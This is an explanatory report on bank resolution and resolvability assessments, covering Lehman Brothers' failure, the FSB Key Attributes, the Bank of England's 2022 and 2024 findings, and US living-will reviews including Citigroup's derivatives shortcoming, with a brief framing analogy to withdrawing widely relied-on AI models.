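# Resolvability assessments and structural changes ordered before a firm fails, in banking and for AI systems

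## What does it mean for a bank to fail in an orderly way?

A bank fails in an orderly way when its shareholders and investors bear the losses, its customers keep access to their money, and no government has to rescue it. Resolution is the process meant to achieve this, carried out by a public authority or, in US planning, through bankruptcy. Since the financial crisis of 2007–08, authorities have also examined large banks while they are still healthy to assess their resolvability, meaning how far each could go through resolution without serious disruption or public money. If an authority finds an obstacle in a bank's structure, funding or operations, it can require the bank to remove it long before any failure. A similar question for AI is whether a developer could, without serious harm, stop running a model that many people and firms rely on, and what it would have to change beforehand.

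The UK had no resolution regime for banks before the crisis. Ramsden (2023), in *The weekend starts here*, a speech he gave as a deputy governor of the Bank of England, recalled that this left the Treasury with two choices. It could let a failing bank go through insolvency, with severe disruption for everyone who depended on it, or use public money to keep it running. The British government chose to use public money. In September 2008 the US government let one large firm, the investment bank Lehman Brothers, go into ordinary insolvency.

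### Lehman Brothers in ordinary insolvency

The United States had a special procedure for failed banks, but it did not cover Lehman. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US deposits, generally takes control of a failed deposit-taking bank and has wide powers over it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Lehman Brothers and IndyMac*, most other financial firms, and the holding companies that own banks, generally went through the courts under the Bankruptcy Code. Lehman's parent company filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008 and reported assets of $639 billion (Financier Worldwide, *Lehman brokerage finalises $44bn worth of settlements*).

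The company that filed for bankruptcy was one of many in the Lehman group. Fleming and Sarkar (2014), in *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers*, count 209 registered subsidiaries, more than $1 trillion of creditor claims in the United States alone, and insolvency proceedings involving over eighty jurisdictions. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international bank standards, put the number of legal entities at 2,985, according to the Risk.net article *Basel Committee urges more simplicity in bank structures*. IFR's *How Lehman was carved up, and hedge funds won big* gives more than 7,000 entities and at least 75 separate bankruptcy proceedings. The counts presumably differ because they include different kinds of entity.

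Lehman's many separate insolvency proceedings did more harm than the number of companies in the group. Under insolvency law, whoever takes charge of an insolvent company owes a duty to that company's creditors and none to its former group. Lehman's subsidiaries had traded with and lent to one another as parts of a single business. Once they were insolvent, they became each other's creditors, with separate lawyers. The US and London brokerage companies alone had claims of about $38 billion to settle and took until October 2012 to reach an agreement in principle, according to Global Insolvency's *Lehman Brothers*.

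This left clients of the London company, Lehman Brothers International (Europe), unable to get their cash and securities back. The company had entered administration, the British procedure in which outside insolvency practitioners take control of a company, after its parent filed in New York. PwC (2008), the accounting firm that supplied the administrators, explained the problem in a witness statement that October. The company held very little of what the clients claimed. Other banks, exchanges, clearing systems and custodians held the rest, and some of these were unwilling or unable to hand it over. In many other cases, the client's contract had allowed Lehman to use the assets for its own purposes. Such a client no longer owned particular shares and had only a claim on an insolvent company.

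The administrators tried to return the assets through a scheme of arrangement, a settlement that binds a whole class of creditors once a court approves it. In August 2009 the High Court ruled that they could not use one for this purpose. One administrator said in The Independent's *Untangling Lehman's assets* that the alternative would take years because they would have to sort through 2,000 client accounts and 33,000 lines of stock. Whittall's *Keeping the lights on at Lehman* reports that they offered clients a consensual agreement instead that November. By the end of 2009 they had returned or released $12.2 billion of client assets, according to PwC's *Lehman Brothers International (Europe) (in administration)*.

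Newell reports in *Lehman Brothers Europe Closes 17-Year Chapter as Court Ends Historic Administration* that the London company had paid all its creditors in full when its administration closed after 17 years. Much of the harm on that side of the group therefore came from delay, because a fund that cannot sell its shares during a market crash can fail long before it is repaid. Creditors elsewhere did worse. More than four years after the filing, the US estate had paid about nine cents in the dollar, according to Financier Worldwide, which was half of what the estate expected to pay by around 2016.

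Insolvency can also end a firm's derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a share price. Their terms commonly let one party terminate when the other becomes insolvent. Each party that terminates is protecting itself, but when thousands do it in the same week, the failed firm loses the contracts that offset its risks, and its former counterparties all rush to replace theirs in the same market. Settling Lehman's privately negotiated derivatives was slow and complicated, with separate processes for different groups of creditors.

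Shared services are the least visible of the links. Large financial groups often place their computer systems, payment processing and support staff in one company that serves the rest. If that company becomes insolvent, or if its customers within the group stop paying, ordinary insolvency law gives its administrator little reason to keep the service going. A subsidiary with plenty of capital may then be unable to process payments. The Basel Committee concluded more generally, in a report quoted by Investment Executive, that complex corporate structures make resolutions "difficult, costly and unpredictable".

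### Recovery, resolution and bail-in

In ordinary insolvency, a court protects the creditors of the failed company. A bank resolution authority must also protect people who would suffer if the bank suddenly stopped working, even if they have no claim on it. It does this by keeping the bank's critical functions going, while the rest of the bank can close. Critical functions are services, such as payments and access to deposits, whose sudden loss would harm the wider economy.

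The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions* (2024), the international standard in this field, separates recovery from resolution. In recovery, a troubled bank still has a reasonable prospect of saving itself. Its own managers remain in charge and use a recovery plan with options such as selling business lines or restructuring debts. Resolution begins when the bank is no longer viable, or is likely to stop being viable, and has no reasonable prospect of becoming viable again. The resolution authority can then remove the managers and override the shareholders. Under the standard, it should step in before losses wipe out all of the bank's equity, because a bank with no equity left is harder to rescue or sell.

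A bank that has rehearsed only its own survival has therefore not prepared for resolution. In the speech *Testing times require time for testing* (2026), Smith, the Bank of England's executive director for resolution, told British banks, "Resolution is more than just deep recovery." She told them to expect that it could bring large changes to their business and leadership.

Bail-in is the tool that most clearly separates resolution from a bailout. It writes down a failed bank's debt or converts it into shares, so that creditors restore the bank's capital. For example, an imaginary bank has assets worth 100 and owes 80 to depositors and 12 to bondholders, leaving shareholders with 8 of equity. The bank then loses 10.

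- The shareholders lose their whole 8, and the authority writes the bonds down by the remaining 2. The bank now has assets of 90 against 80 of deposits and 10 of bonds. It has no capital, so nobody would want to deal with it.
- The authority converts 8 of the remaining 10 of bonds into new shares. The bank now has 80 of deposits, 2 of bonds and 8 of equity, and the former bondholders own it.

The depositors have lost nothing and the bank can open in the morning. If the loss were above 12, however, the bonds could no longer restore the full 8 of capital, so the outcome depends on how much of this debt the bank has issued beforehand. Bail-in also does not fix whatever caused the loss, so the FSB provides for authorities to combine it with new management and a new business plan.

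Creditors have two protections under the same standard. Losses must generally follow the order that would apply in a liquidation, with shareholders first and subordinated debt (debt that ranks below the bank's other debts) before senior debt. Any creditor who receives less than they would have in a liquidation has a right to compensation. *Planning to fail* (Smith, 2026) explains that in the UK the Treasury would pay this compensation and later recover the money from the industry.

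### The main strategies

Authorities choose a strategy for each bank in advance. For large groups the Bank of England (2023) distinguishes single from multiple points of entry.

Under a **single point of entry** strategy, only the top holding company enters resolution or bankruptcy. If a subsidiary makes large losses, the debt it owes the holding company is written down, which passes the losses up to the holding company's own investors. The subsidiaries that hold deposits and make payments stay open. The strategy is meant to keep subsidiaries from following their parent into insolvency, as Lehman's London company did.

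In a **multiple-point-of-entry** resolution, authorities apply their powers to two or more parts of the group, such as regional businesses in different countries. Each part needs its own loss-absorbing capacity (equity and debt available for bail-in) and must be able to run without the others. The group may break up into these parts. The approach suits banks whose foreign subsidiaries already raise their own money locally.

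**Transfer.** The authority sells all or part of the failed bank to a healthy one. If no buyer is ready, it moves the business into a bridge bank, a temporary company under public control, and sells it later. Under the FSB standard, authorities should be able to make these transfers without the consent of creditors or shareholders, and a transfer alone should not count as a default under the bank's contracts.

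A small bank whose failure would not disturb the wider system can go through insolvency and close. In the UK's modified insolvency procedure, the deposit insurance scheme first pays out protected deposits, up to £120,000 per depositor, or funds their transfer to another bank. The bank is then wound up in the ordinary way.

In the UK, the plan for handling a bank's failure depends largely on the bank's size. Smith writes that under the policy in force since January 2026, banks with more than £40 billion of assets should expect a bail-in strategy. The Bank of England decides case by case between bail-in and transfer for banks with £25 billion to £40 billion, and insolvency is the likely route for smaller banks. The Bank of England is not bound by these plans when a bank actually fails. When the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, officials prepared for an insolvency and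 a transfer at the same time.

The legal route also depends on the country. The Bank of England is the UK's resolution authority and would carry out a bail-in under its statutory powers. US bank holding companies write their resolution plans, often called living wills, on the assumption that the parent will file for ordinary bankruptcy. In 2010, Congress gave the FDIC a separate power to resolve holding companies, but the companies are not allowed to rely on it in their plans.

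### Days to act and years to prepare

Bank runs have become very fast, and Smith concludes from the failure of Silicon Valley Bank that authorities may have only "a matter of days" to carry out a resolution. The changes that make a large bank resolvable take longer than that. A bank must sell bail-in debt while investors still trust it, and UK rules require the debt to have at least a year to run. The bank needs the agreement of the other parties to change the termination clauses in its contracts. Moving a business from one legal entity to another can require new licences, new systems and the transfer of staff and customers.

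British banks had more than two years to meet new resolvability requirements. The Bank of England and its supervisory arm published their assessment rules in July 2019. The Bank's *Resolvability Assessment Framework* gives January 2022 as the original deadline for achieving the required outcomes, and records a later extension to January 2023 for mid-sized banks.

Even an authority with strong emergency powers needs to prepare before a bank fails. Under the FSB standard, an authority should be able to make other companies in the group keep supplying essential services, and to suspend termination rights triggered by the resolution itself. But the suspension should be short, for example no more than two business days. It gives officials time to complete a sale or a bail-in that they have already worked out. They cannot use it to create debt that the bank never issued, or to find out which company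 employs the people who run the payment system. A foreign court may also have to recognise an order before it has any effect on assets abroad, and recognition is quicker if lawyers have studied the process beforehand.

### The Key Attributes

The Basel Committee's *Report and recommendations of the Cross-border Bank Resolution Group* (March 2010) found that international finance had expanded at an unprecedented pace before the crisis, while the tools for handling a cross-border bank failure had not kept up. In October 2011 the FSB adopted its twelve Key Attributes, which cover matters from the authority's legal powers to the sharing of information between countries. G20 leaders endorsed them the following month. The FSB added guidance in 2014 and revised part of that guidance in April 2024, but the text of the Key Attributes has not changed since 2011, according to its *Summary of document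 history* (2024).

Key Attribute 10 sets the international standard both for the assessments and for the powers to order changes in advance. It calls on authorities to assess resolvability regularly, at least for the institutions whose failure could threaten the global system. The FSB's guidance divides the work into three stages:

1. *Feasibility.* Which strategies could the authorities carry out at short notice, with the legal powers and the practical capacity that they have now?
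2. *Credibility.* What would each feasible strategy do to the financial system and the economy? A plan that works on paper is not credible if carrying it out would itself cause unacceptable damage.
3. *Improvement.* What must change in the plan, or in the bank's structure or operations, and by when?

Assessors must ask, among other things, whether payments and other critical services could continue, how exposed the group's companies are to one another, whether the bank could produce accurate information quickly enough, and whether foreign authorities would cooperate. The FSB describes the result as qualitative and "not binary", so assessors judge how resolvable the bank is and list what needs fixing. The FSB also says that the criteria for judging the wider impact of a failure are at an early stage, so two competent authorities could disagree about the same bank.

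So that a bank cannot simply ignore an assessment, Key Attribute 10.5 says that authorities should have powers to require changes to a firm's "business practices, structure or organisation" where necessary to make resolution less complex and less costly. Authorities should also consider whether to make a bank place its critical functions in legally and operationally independent entities that are shielded from problems elsewhere in the group. When they use these powers, they must consider the effect on the soundness of the continuing business, because the bank pays for a reorganisation now and the benefit comes only if it fails. The FSB's standards are not legally binding, so an authority has these powers only where its national law grants them.

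## How does the Bank of England judge whether a bank is resolvable?

Under its Resolvability Assessment Framework, the Bank of England requires the largest banks to assess their own resolvability. It then reviews and tests their work and publishes findings on each bank by name. It finished the first round in 2022 and the second in 2024, and expects to finish the third in June 2027.

### From self-assessment to published findings

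For the largest banks, the process described in the Bank of England's *Resolvability assessment of major UK banks* (2024) has four steps:

1. The bank assesses its own preparations against the Bank of England's policies, given the resolution strategy that the Bank has chosen for it. It must also look for obstacles peculiar to its own structure or business.
2. The bank reports the results to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. For the 2024 round, the banks reported in October 2023 and sent updates in January 2024.
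3. Bank of England officials compare the report with the Bank's policies and examine how thoroughly the bank checked its own work. Since the second round, they have also set timed exercises.
4. The bank publishes a summary of its report, and the Bank of England publishes its findings at the same time.

Mid-sized banks with a bail-in or transfer strategy must achieve the same outcomes in a way that suits their size. The Bank of England said in a July 2025 consultation that it also assesses these banks, but that it does not require them to file regular reports or publish summaries and makes no public statement about them. The framework also covers foreign banks' important UK subsidiaries, but not their UK branches.

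According to the Bank of England's original policy statement of 2019, publishing the findings gives banks a reason to improve and helps shareholders and investors judge what they could lose if a bank failed. The Bank also uses the findings in a separate assessment of whether resolution would be feasible and credible, the two questions with which the FSB's guidance begins. The law requires this assessment, and under the 2019 policy the Bank makes it every year.

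### The three outcomes and their eight barriers

A bank must achieve three outcomes to count as resolvable. The Bank of England lists eight common impediments under these outcomes. It calls them "barriers", and a bank has to remove them.

The first outcome is adequate financial resources, and it has three barriers. The bank must hold enough loss-absorbing capacity to meet the UK requirement, known as MREL. It must also support rapid valuations, because a bail-in requires an estimate of the loss. The Bank of England would appoint an independent valuer, who would have to learn the failing bank's systems within days and use them to estimate how much capital it needed. If the valuer underestimated the loss, the bank would reopen with too little capital. The imaginary bank with assets of 100 that lost 10 and reopened with 8 of capital would have reopened with only 4 if its true loss had been 14.

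The remaining financial barrier is funding in resolution. A bank with restored capital can still run out of cash if its depositors withdraw their money, so it must be able to forecast its cash needs and identify assets it could pledge for a loan. The Bank of England could lend to a bank in resolution, but it expects the bank to use its own resources first.

Continuity and restructuring, the second outcome, has four barriers:

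- The bank's financial contracts must not end early merely because it has entered resolution.
- Staff, systems and suppliers must keep working for it, which the Bank of England calls operational continuity.
- The bank must keep its access to financial market infrastructure, meaning the systems that process payments and settle trades.
- It must be able to plan a restructuring that fixes the cause of its failure. It would have to deliver this plan within a month of entering resolution.

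The third outcome, coordination and communication, has a single barrier covering management, governance and communication. The bank must keep key posts filled, ensure its directors can make decisions quickly, and keep staff, customers and authorities informed. It must also be ready to work with a bail-in administrator, whom the Bank of England can appoint to control the voting rights of all the bank's shares.

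These abilities depend on one another. For example, selling a business changes the value of a bank's remaining assets and the cash it can expect. A bank could therefore have a sound valuation model and restructuring plan but still fail to produce one consistent set of figures. HSBC and Santander UK, whose groups have multiple-point-of-entry strategies, must also prepare to separate parts of the group from one another.

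### The grades

The Bank of England gives each bank a finding for each outcome, and one weak barrier is enough to produce an adverse finding. It uses five terms:

| Finding | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No material issues currently identified | The Bank has found nothing that fits the terms below, but may do so later |
| Area for further enhancement | The bank needs to do more work to reduce the risks of carrying out a resolution |
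| Shortcoming | The issue *may* impede the Bank in carrying out its preferred strategy |
| Deficiency | The issue *is likely to* impede the Bank in carrying out that strategy |
| Substantive impediment | The issue falls under a formal legal process, through which the Bank can direct the bank to remove it |

Officials must judge whether an issue "may" or "is likely to" impede a resolution, and the Bank of England attaches no percentage to either phrase. It describes both deficiencies and substantive impediments as serious issues likely to impede a resolution. The difference between them is mainly legal, because a substantive impediment brings in the power of direction, which the Bank of England (2024) covers in a policy statement issued under the Banking Act 2009.

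If a bank cannot show that it has tried to fix an area for further enhancement, the Bank of England may reclassify it as a shortcoming, even if the weakness itself has not changed. US authorities also use the words "shortcoming" and "deficiency", but with their own definitions and procedures.

### The findings of 2022 and 2024

The Bank of England found shortcomings at three of the eight major banks in 2022, and only at Standard Chartered in 2024. It found no deficiencies or substantive impediments in either year. The table lists the barriers behind each adverse finding.

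| Bank | Strategy | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barclays | Single point of entry | Enhancement: valuations, restructuring | Enhancement: valuations, operational continuity, restructuring |
| HSBC | Multiple point of entry | Shortcoming: funding, restructuring, access to market infrastructure. Enhancement: valuations, governance | Enhancement: funding, valuations |
| Lloyds | Single point of entry | Shortcoming: funding | Enhancement: valuations |
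| Nationwide | Single point of entry | Enhancement: funding | No material issues |
| NatWest | Single point of entry | Enhancement: funding, operational continuity | No material issues |
| Santander UK | Multiple point of entry | No material issues | No material issues |
| Standard Chartered | Single point of entry | Shortcoming: funding, valuations, restructuring. Enhancement: governance | Shortcoming: restructuring. Enhancement: valuations |
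| Virgin Money UK | Single point of entry | Enhancement: funding, valuations, restructuring, governance | Enhancement: restructuring |

Funding was the most common weakness in 2022, affecting six of the eight banks. The Bank of England's *Resolvability assessment of major UK banks* (2022) found that many banks relied on their everyday systems and had not shown that these could produce the extra analysis a resolution would require. HSBC, Lloyds and Standard Chartered all had shortcomings in funding, which at HSBC and Standard Chartered included problems forecasting which assets they could pledge for loans. Nationwide and Virgin Money UK had a milder form of this weakness. NatWest had only recently completed its systems and needed to check them further.

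HSBC's other shortcomings partly reflected its size and structure. It needed to prepare for a wider range of restructuring actions, including some that would greatly change the group. It also had no central record of its less important links to payment and settlement systems, and this gap could have caused delay and legal risk. Standard Chartered had not identified and evaluated all its restructuring options, and its valuation models did not adapt well to new assumptions.

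The Bank of England concluded in 2022 that a major UK bank "could enter resolution safely", but it had not tested any of the banks' capabilities itself. Its officials had reviewed documents and relied on what the banks told them about their own checks, which varied in quality.

The 2024 round included direct tests of the financial outcome. On two dates in late 2023, each bank had 24 hours to forecast its cash needs over 180 days in a hypothetical failure. Each bank entered resolution on day 90 of the scenario in the first test, and had to rework its figures when the Bank of England moved this to day 65 for the second. Each bank also had three business days to assemble the documents for an independent valuer. In other exercises, the banks valued their assets and liabilities, and showed how they checked their data on bail-in debt and how they obtained legal advice that the debt qualified.

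By 2024 the banks had dealt with most of the earlier problems. Counted by barrier, the number of shortcomings fell from seven in 2022 to one. Lloyds had fixed its liquidity analysis, and HSBC no longer had any shortcomings. Standard Chartered had made progress in identifying restructuring options, but the Bank of England now found a shortcoming in its ability to plan how to carry them out.

The closer tests also found new problems, mainly in valuations. Lloyds needed to value its assets and liabilities in more detail and prepare better information for the valuer. Some banks' analysis of how their estimates would change under different assumptions was too simple. Few had tried changing several assumptions at once, although interest rates, property prices and loan losses could all move together in a real failure.

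The Bank of England made more findings about Barclays in 2024 than in 2022. Barclays had still not shown that it could produce valuations on time or described its restructuring options in enough detail, and some of its service contracts lacked terms to keep them running in resolution. The increase may reflect a stricter policy on operational continuity rather than worse preparations. That policy took effect in January 2023 and extended the requirements from critical functions to core business lines. Virgin Money UK still needed to check that its capabilities would work together under time pressure.

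Banks that rehearsed a failure realistically, with directors taking part and new information arriving during the exercise, were generally better able to show that their preparations worked. In a minority of banks the board had been little involved, and in isolated cases it was unfamiliar with key ideas about resolution. The Bank of England's own tests found more important issues than some banks' internal audit departments had. That is a good reason to trust the 2022 findings less, since they relied heavily on the banks' own checks. Still, the new tests found nothing that the Bank thought likely to obstruct a resolution.

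### How much the grades can show

The grades describe whether a bank could do certain tasks, most of which concern information and planning. They do not measure the probability that a resolution would succeed. The Bank of England says that resolvability is a spectrum, and it does not pass or fail banks. It also warns against ranking banks by their findings, because their businesses and strategies differ and the quality of their evidence varied. Nationwide's clean result in 2024 therefore does not show that it would be easier to resolve than Barclays. Nationwide is a building society, owned by its members, and might have to become a company during its resolution.

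The funding grade covers a bank's ability to forecast its need for cash and monitor what it has. The Bank of England sets no extra requirement for how much cash a bank should hold for resolution, and does not assess the amount. The banks reported more than £550 billion of loss-absorbing capacity in total in 2024, up from over £500 billion in 2022. But the detailed tests covered their data and procedures, and did not check whether they held enough of this capacity.

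The assessments also leave out anything beyond the bank's control, including how well prepared the authorities are. They assume that authorities in different countries will cooperate as intended. That is a large assumption for HSBC, which had about $3 trillion of assets and would need several authorities to act together.

No failure has yet properly tested these grades. The Bank of England noted in 2022 that the UK had not resolved a large bank since creating its resolution regime. The British arm of Silicon Valley Bank went through resolution in 2023, but it was much smaller and outside the published assessments. The Bank also says that market measures of expected government bailouts have fallen considerably since 2007–08. This suggests that investors take the prospect of losses more seriously, but it is weak evidence about whether a particular bank could produce a valuation over a weekend.

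Confidence in resolution now also affects how much capital banks need. In a letter to the banks' chief financial officers, *Preparations for the third Resolvability Assessment Framework (RAF) assessment*, Smith (2026) notes that credible resolution arrangements were one reason the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee lowered its benchmark for capital across the banking system. If the authorities have overestimated how well resolution would work, banks may enter a crisis with too little capital as well as inadequate plans.

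### The third assessment

The 2026–27 assessment focuses on continuity and restructuring, the outcome in which Standard Chartered still had a shortcoming. The banks' reports were due on 2 October 2026. Publication is planned for June 2027, so the 2024 findings remain the latest on any named bank as of early October 2026.

Each bank works through one hypothetical failure, using the deadlines in Smith's letter. Within 48 hours, the bank must provide data on every liability that might be subject to bail-in. The Bank of England chooses a date for these figures that is not a month end, presumably so the bank cannot reuse its regular accounts. The bank then has four weeks to estimate how much of this debt the authorities would need to write down.

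For the restructuring test, the bank has two weeks to list its credible options and say which it would choose. The Bank of England then selects one or more options that are difficult enough to be a real test, and the bank has four weeks to write a detailed plan for them. It has one week to draft a transitional service agreement, a contract under which the group would keep supplying services such as computing to a business it had sold or separated. It must also revise its estimate of the write-down within four weeks to reflect the chosen restructuring.

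This is more demanding than the earlier exercises because the bank cannot know in advance which option it will have to plan, and its answers have to be consistent with each other. Officials will also go through each bank's bail-in instructions with its staff and discuss how it would keep access to payment and settlement systems. The banks will still provide some evidence themselves. For example, each bank runs its own test of whether it can find the details of its financial contracts within 48 hours, and reports the results.

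Banks may write their own scenario, but the economic and market stress must be at least about as severe as in the Bank of England's 2025 stress test of bank capital. The bank must assume that its reputation suffers from the start and that its early attempts at recovery bring little or no benefit. It must also assume that withdrawals are large and persistent enough to exceed those in its main internal liquidity test, and that it has already borrowed from central banks. Smith also tells banks to consider staff shortages and computer failures. The bank's core equity should not fall to zero at the low point, so the exercise leaves out the harder case of an authority that acts too late.

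The four-week tasks suit a bank that declines slowly enough for officials to prepare, while the 48-hour tasks are more informative about a sudden failure like Silicon Valley Bank's.

The assessments are also becoming less frequent. In 2022 the Bank of England planned to repeat them every two years, but it later postponed the third by a year and does not expect a fourth before 2029–30. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS10/26* (2026) describes the new approach as fewer assessments with more realistic testing. Banks must keep their preparations up to date between assessments, but the public may wait three years or more to learn of a new weakness.

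In April 2026 the PRA raised the threshold for regular reports and public findings from £50 billion to £100 billion of retail deposits. Its parent, the Bank of England (2026), justified the change on the grounds that smaller and simpler banks pose less risk. The threshold rose by more than economic growth alone would have implied. The Bank explained in its consultation that the larger increase would, other things being equal, keep the same banks in scope, so that officials could compare similar firms and design suitable tests for them.

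UK Finance (2025), the banking industry's trade body, objected that the thresholds in different rules no longer matched, which made it harder for banks to plan their growth. The £50 billion threshold once also applied to the stress test and to the leverage ratio, a limit on borrowing relative to a bank's size. The leverage rule now starts at £70 billion of retail deposits, and the stress test uses a bank's share of UK lending. The Prudential Regulation Authority replied that some staggering is useful because a growing bank then does not face several new requirements at once. A bank with £90 billion of retail deposits must still prepare for resolution, but its customers and investors will not see the Bank of England's findings.

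## How do the Federal Reserve and the FDIC judge a living will?

Large US banking groups write their own resolution plans, and two agencies decide whether the plans would work. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises bank holding companies. The FDIC takes over insured banks when they fail. A plan fails the legal test only if both agencies find it inadequate, as they did in April 2016 with the plans of five of the eight largest US groups. They have not jointly failed any plan that those eight groups filed in 2019 or later.

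### The test in section 165(d)

Section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 in response to the financial crisis, requires each group to write a living will that explains how it could go through a "rapid and orderly resolution" if it failed. The agencies may jointly determine that the plan is "not credible" or that it "would not facilitate an orderly resolution" under the US Bankruptcy Code, and either finding is enough for the plan to fail.

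In a letter to Citigroup, the Federal Reserve and FDIC (2026) say that an orderly resolution of a group of this kind means reorganising or liquidating the company in bankruptcy within a reasonable time and in a way that substantially reduces the risk of serious harm to US financial stability. The definition gives no figure for "reasonable" or "substantially", so officials must use judgement, as the Bank of England's do when they decide whether an issue "may" impede a resolution. Because the definition refers only to US stability, harm to a foreign subsidiary's customers would not by itself cause a plan to fail, although the agencies do ask which foreign authorities would have to cooperate.

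The US agencies therefore assess a company's proposal for a bankruptcy that neither agency would run, whereas the Bank of England assesses whether it could use its own powers to carry out a strategy it chose.

### Who files, and how often

Bank holding companies with at least $250 billion in assets must file living wills, as must some with between $100 billion and $250 billion. So must any US bank holding company that regulators class as globally systemic, whatever its size, and any other financial company that the government has designated.

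The eight largest US groups file every two years and alternate between full and targeted plans. A targeted plan is a subset of a full one. It updates the core figures on capital and liquidity and the plan for recapitalising the group, describes any material changes since the last plan, and answers questions that the agencies set in advance. For the 2025 plans, the Federal Reserve and FDIC (2024) asked Citigroup two questions:

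- How would it keep its critical operations going if it had much less capital and cash after filing for bankruptcy than it needed?
- Which approvals or other actions would it need from foreign authorities, how would it get them, and what could stand in the way?

The agencies put the same two topics to all eight groups.

Most foreign groups file only reduced plans. A middle tier of domestic and foreign groups files every three years, also alternating between full and targeted plans. In *Statement by Vice Chairman Travis Hill* (2024), Hill, who now chairs the FDIC, supported an extension that gave these groups until October 2025 to file their next plans. He also welcomed the agencies' clarification that a foreign group need not describe its global resolution plan if it has no access to that plan.

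### Shortcomings, deficiencies and split votes

The agencies grade weaknesses as shortcomings or deficiencies. According to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce results of resolution plan review* (2024), a shortcoming "raises questions about the feasibility of the plan", while a deficiency "could undermine" its feasibility. These descriptions are similar, and the two grades differ more clearly in their consequences.

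A plan with a joint shortcoming still passes. The agencies tell the group what to fix and usually check the fix in its next plan. If they agree that the problem remains, they may fail that plan. A plan with a joint deficiency fails the section 165(d) test. The group must correct and resubmit it, and the agencies can impose sanctions if the new version is still inadequate.

Under Section 165(d), the two agencies can fail a plan only if they act jointly. If one finds a deficiency and the other finds only a shortcoming, the weakness counts as a shortcoming under their rule. The group must still fix it, but the plan passes.

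Requiring both agencies to agree makes a failing grade harder to reach and lets the more lenient agency block one. The requirement makes some sense, because the test is loose enough for competent officials to disagree and the sanctions can be heavy. But the agencies also have different stakes in the decision. The FDIC would have to deal with the failed bank and pay its insured depositors, yet it cannot fail a plan on its own.

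### The findings since 2019

The table shows the new findings on the eight largest US groups in the four most recent rounds.

| Plans filed | New shortcomings | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, State Street, Wells Fargo | Producing reliable data under stress | Closed after the 2021 plans |
| 2021 | Citigroup | Data quality and data management | Still open in May 2026 |
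| 2023 | Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase | Derivatives | Closed after the 2025 plans |
| 2025 | None | | |

Most of these findings concern a group's ability to produce information. In 2019, the agencies found that six groups could not be relied on to produce the data for their own strategies in stressed conditions. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce results of resolution plan review* (2022) reported that all six had addressed this weakness, but that the agencies had found a new shortcoming in Citigroup's data quality. A group can evidently satisfy the agencies on one use of its data while the data remain poor.

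In May 2026 the agencies reported on the plans that the eight groups and 56 foreign banking organisations had filed in July 2025. They found no shortcomings or deficiencies in any of the plans, according to the FDIC's *Agencies Publish Resolution Plan Feedback Letters* (2026). Mondaq's *A Lighter Supervisory Touch, But Not A Lower Bar* reports that at least some of the eight had received a shortcoming in every earlier round.

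Better preparation is one of several possible explanations for the clean result. The Mondaq commentary suggests that supervision may have changed too. The 2026 letters contain much less instruction about the next plans than earlier letters did, and leave each group to examine and adapt its own capabilities. The commentary also mentions reduced supervisory resources.

The number of shortcomings officials find may also depend on the type of plan. They found six new shortcomings in the full plans of 2019 and four in those of 2023, but one in the targeted plans of 2021 and none in those of 2025. Four rounds are too few to establish a pattern, but a targeted plan gives officials less material to find fault with. The eight groups' next full plans are due in 2027, and if officials find no shortcomings in them, that would be stronger evidence of improvement than the 2025 result.

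The agencies probably scrutinized the foreign groups less closely. The Federal Reserve's *Agency Feedback Letters for 2026* (2026) lists a separate letter to each of the eight US groups but a single template letter for 53 foreign ones. Many foreign groups have fairly small US operations, so this may be a sensible use of officials' time, but it means that a finding of "no shortcomings" can follow very different amounts of checking.

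Another 15 groups, five domestic and ten foreign, filed plans in October 2025. They include American Express, Northern Trust, Barclays, BNP Paribas and Deutsche Bank, according to RegReport's *Public parts of ‘living wills’ for 15 large domestic, foreign banking companies* (2025). The agencies published their letters to these groups on 29 September 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters for 15 banking organizations* (2026).

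### Citigroup's data and derivatives

Citigroup's case shows how the grades work in practice, because it has involved a long-running shortcoming, a split vote and a successful repair.

In October 2020 the Federal Reserve issued a consent order (a formal enforcement action that the company agrees to) over weaknesses at Citigroup, including in its data management. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC then found a related shortcoming in Citigroup's 2021 resolution plan. They announced it in November 2022 and gave the company until 31 January 2023 to submit a plan to fix it.

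While reviewing the next plan, filed in 2023, officials tested how Citigroup would unwind its derivatives. A failed group has to sell these contracts, let them run out or close them early, and its subsidiaries need capital and cash in the meantime. Citigroup's plan depended on estimates of how much of each they would need. If the estimates were too low, a subsidiary could run out of money during the bankruptcy.

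The agencies gave Citigroup a scenario with different inputs from those in its plan and asked for the calculation twice. Citigroup had to answer in a short time in the "fast run", then had longer in the "slow run" and could check the figures through its normal governance procedures. The agencies wanted to see whether Citigroup could still produce accurate figures quickly if its failure differed from the one in its plan.

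Citigroup's forecasting systems could not incorporate updated stress scenarios and assumptions. Its data were unreliable, and its controls were too weak to compensate. As a result, its estimates of the capital and cash it would need were materially inaccurate. Citigroup also failed to show that it could model the unwinding of its portfolio counterparty by counterparty, which is necessary for dividing the portfolio into separate parts.

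Citigroup did better in other parts of the review. When the agencies changed the conditions in a test of collateral (the assets a bank pledges to secure its obligations), Citigroup showed that its everyday processes could handle the changes. It also showed that it could use its daily cash forecasts in a resolution.

The agencies agreed on the facts about the derivatives, but the Federal Reserve's board considered the weakness a shortcoming and the FDIC considered it a deficiency because of its "magnitude and impact". The FDIC therefore concluded that the plan was not credible or would not facilitate an orderly resolution. Under the rule for split findings, the weakness counted as a shortcoming and the plan passed.

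The FDIC's board was divided. In *Statement by Vice Chairman Travis Hill regarding Feedback*, Hill (2024) explained that he had voted against finding a deficiency because the underlying data problems were old and already the subject of several enforcement actions. He argued that Citigroup was partway through a repair that would take years and that its managers had made the work a priority. This is a good argument against adding another penalty, but it is less convincing on the question in section 165(d), which is whether the plan would work. A bank can fail before it finishes a repair, and it would then have to rely on the systems it has.

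### What evidence closed the derivatives issue?

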